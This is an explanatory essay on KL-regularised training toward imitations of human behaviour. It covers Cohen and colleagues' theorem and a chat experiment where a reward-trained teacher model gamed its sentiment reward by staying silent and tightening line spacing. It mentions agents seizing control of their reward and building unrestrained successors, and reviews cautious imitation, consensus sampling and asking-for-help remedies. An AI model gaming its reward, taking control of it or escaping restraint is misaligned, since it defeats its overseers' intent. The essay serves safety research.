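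*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that making a system optimise less strongly in this way will probably reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile, because it holds back the system's good plans along with its bad ones.

### Close to the model, far from the human

Nobody can write down the exact probabilities of a person's actions, so designers train a model to predict those actions and use the model as the base policy. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program can stay very close to such a model and still be infinitely far from the human's own policy.

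The proof needs only a simple example in which the trusted human's coin always lands tails. The model has learned this almost perfectly, but gives heads a probability of 1%. The program also plays heads 1% of the time.

| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Program from model | 0 |
| Human from model | −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 |
| Program from human | Infinite |

The program sometimes does what the human never does, even though the model is good and the program matches it exactly. A more accurate model does not fix this as long as the probability of heads stays above zero.

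The order of the two policies in the formula matters. Training a model on human acts makes the human's divergence from the model small, because training penalises the model whenever it gives a low probability to something the human did. But it penalises the model very little for giving a small probability to something the human would never do. For example, a model with a 1% chance of sending a client's file to a stranger would look excellent in almost any test.

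### Why the limit weakens in new situations

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealised learner called Solomonoff induction. It assigns an initial weight to every computer program that could predict the human's acts, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. As it observes the human's acts, it shifts weight to the programs that predicted them well.

Suppose one program predicts Ines's behaviour accurately. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until she first moves abroad, and from then on predicts that she will do whatever earns the most reward. If Ines has never moved abroad, the learner cannot tell the two programs apart, however much of her past behaviour it has seen. It must therefore keep some weight on the second program. If that program is 14 bits longer, it keeps at least 1/16,384 of the first one's weight.

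When Ines moves abroad, an assistant limited by this learner can follow the second program. The switch uses at most 14 × ln 2, or about 9.7 nats, of the assistant's limit if the first program had nearly all the weight. After that, the assistant can pursue the reward without using any more of the limit. Fourteen bits is unrealistically short for such a program, but the reasoning is the same for longer ones.

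The theorem shows that this holds in general. After any event that has never happened before, there is a policy with limited KL divergence that earns nearly the highest possible reward, as the learner predicts it. The limit depends on a constant and on how many bits it takes to describe the event, the goal and one number used in the search for a good policy. It does not depend on how safely the human behaves or how long the program acts afterwards.

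More data helps only because simple events stop being new once they have happened. The new events an adult meets take longer to describe than the simple ones a one-month-old baby meets all the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. A safe KL budget can therefore grow only extremely slowly as data accumulate.

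The result is alarming only if the program can plan well enough to find the high-reward policy and if getting nearly the maximum reward is dangerous, for instance because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward. No real computer can run Solomonoff induction, but Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, and argue that its failure should make people wary of systems that come closer to it. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how soon a practical system would fail.

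Total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. It treats raising an act's probability from 0% to 1% the same as raising it from 50% to 51%, so it gives no special protection against acts the human never takes.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training a language model to play a teacher in a written chat. Mixtral, an openly available model, played the student and also served as the teacher's base policy. Another program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each chat ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

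The researchers gave the teacher a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole chat. This was stricter than the usual per-token penalty, which they had struggled to tune because it either had no effect on the teacher or kept it from learning anything.

With 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Empty replies took up almost no space, so the teacher could collect many in one chat. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy with moderate success.

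The teacher spent most of its budget in the first few turns. Once the chat contained several silences, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. Silence was as frequent in longer chats as in shorter ones when the total budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. The average divergence per token can therefore be small even when the program has stopped behaving like a human altogether.

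Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untrained teacher above the 10-nat version 85% of the time and above the 20-nat version 89%.

A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough for the trained policy to always do something that the base policy does once in 22,000 chats. Cohen and colleagues think real teachers stonewall their students less often than that, so the trained teacher probably differed more from real people than from Mixtral. This is a guess, since nobody counted how often real teachers do it. Mixtral also learned from text that includes blank forms and broken transcripts as well as real conversations.

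The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the teacher had not learned enough. They say that today's systems are too weak to show the failure the theorem describes, and that the result was bad but not catastrophic. The theory also predicts that high-reward policies will be simple because they maximise reward. Silence is simple anyway, so the experiment did not test that step. It does support the claim that training for reward can amplify simple behaviour that a model of humans does not rule out.

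### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a more cautious base policy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps several models of the human that fit her past acts reasonably well. It takes each act with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the human for help.

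Suppose three models of Ines are still plausible when a bill arrives.

| | Pay | Query the bill | Cancel the contract | Ask Ines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 9% | 1% | |
| Second model | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Third model | 85% | 10% | 5% | |
| Average of the three | 85% | 13% | 2% | 0% |
| Cautious imitator | 80% | 9% | 0% | 11% |

If the average served as the base policy, an assistant could cancel every contract with a KL divergence of 3.9 nats. With the cautious imitator as the base policy, the divergence would be infinite, because one plausible model gives zero probability to Ines cancelling them.

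If the correct model of Ines is among those the imitator considers, the lowest probability they assign to an action is never higher than her true probability of taking it. A program that stays close to the cautious imitator therefore stays at least as close to Ines, a guarantee that the coin example showed was missing.

Cohen and colleagues describe this as a change from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Under the first principle, a program with a learned model of the human can rule out only actions it can establish she would never take. Under the second, it also avoids actions when it can't tell whether she would ever take them, and asks her instead.

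In a simulated example, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It started with about half a million possible models of her habits. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked her about 487 questions on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Clients wanted a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so it consulted her on about 4% of recommendations. But the simulation was designed so that one of the models matched her true habits, which never changed.

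The general guarantee is far weaker. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the chance of asking eventually falls towards zero, because the sum of its cubes over all time is finite. The bound on that sum is

*A* × (24/*w* + 12) / *α*³

where *A* is the number of possible acts, *w* the initial weight on the correct model, and *α* a setting that controls how many models the imitator takes seriously. To be 99% sure of always including the correct model, *α* must be at most a hundredth of *w*. With three acts and an initial weight of one in a million, the bound is about 7 × 10<sup>31</sup>. The imitator may do far better than this, but the theorem doesn't promise Ines fewer questions within her lifetime.

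There was also no practical version of the cautious imitator when Cohen and colleagues published their proposal in 2024. They suggested that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but were reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there was good reason to think the group covered every relevant possibility. They also accepted that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a very capable system achieves.

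### Newer ways to ask or abstain

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that can run on existing models. One of several models generates an answer, and the program compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. The program is likely to accept the answer if they roughly agree, and likely to reject it if only one or two models assign it a high probability. After a set number of rejections, the program abstains.

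If the program makes at most ten attempts, its risk of a harmful answer is at most ten times the average risk of the safest models in the group. The designer has to say how many models to rely on, but doesn't need to know which ones are safest. Even harmless models often assign very different probabilities to the same long answer, so the program may abstain too often to be useful. The guarantee also covers only one request at a time, and small risks can add up over many requests.

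Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, studied an agent that asks a mentor for help whenever its situation is too unlike any it has asked about before. They proved that the agent can eventually perform nearly as well as the mentor, even when some mistakes are irreversible, while asking less and less often. To prove this, they assumed that what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones.

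The number of questions depends heavily on how many features describe a situation. With *n* features and *T* decisions, it grows in proportion to *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup>. The table gives this quantity for 10,000 decisions. It omits the other factors in the bound, so it shows only how quickly the number of questions grows as features are added.

| Features | *T*<sup>(2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)</sup> for 10,000 decisions |
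|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | about 2,150 |
| 5 | about 4,640 |
| 10 | about 6,580 |

A payment easily has ten relevant features, so a designer has to choose a few that matter or accept a great many questions.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes making an agent wary of novelty by having it believe that a huge loss, −*L*, is possible, although its real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying something new and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's expected reward falls to −1 or below.

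They proved that if *L* is large enough, the agent will not cause any event that a short program can describe unless a mentor has caused it first. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the *L* required. The agent is still impossible to compute exactly, and it avoids good novelties along with bad ones. It might also build a successor that lacks the same restraint, and the mentor might be unable to stop it.

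### One person's record

These theories assume either that the designer knows the human's probabilities or that the data grow without limit. An assistant for one principal has perhaps a few thousand acts to learn from, far too few to establish that something is rare.

If an act never appears among *n* independent acts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A thousand recorded acts without a certain harm therefore show only that Ines causes it less than about 0.3% of the time. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% could raise that rate to 30%. To show that the harm happens at most once in a million acts, the assistant would need about three million recorded acts without it, which would take some 820 years to collect at ten a day.

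A provider could start with a model of many people and adjust it to Ines, much as the study of data permissions combined each user's answers with those of similar users. This would make common disasters easier to rule out, since few people wire their savings to strangers. But the guarantee would then be about people like Ines, and her own record would correct the model only where she has acted often enough. The cautious imitator also has too little data about her, so many models of her remain plausible and it will ask a lot of questions.

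Unprecedented situations are also much more common in one person's life than in a whole population's data. A first house move or hospital stay is easy to describe but may not appear in her record. A household assistant is unlikely to plan well enough to exploit such situations as the theorem describes. The more ordinary risk is that it will guess, because a simple KL penalty does not make it stop and ask.

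Comparing several models is probably the most useful idea to borrow. An assistant could train a few small models on Ines's record and ask her whenever their predictions of what she would do differ. The theoretical guarantee would not hold, because models trained on the same record share its gaps and can all make the same wrong prediction. All of them would predict the next transfer to her brother, and sending it would be perfectly safe by the mathematical definition, because the standard is what the trusted human used to do.
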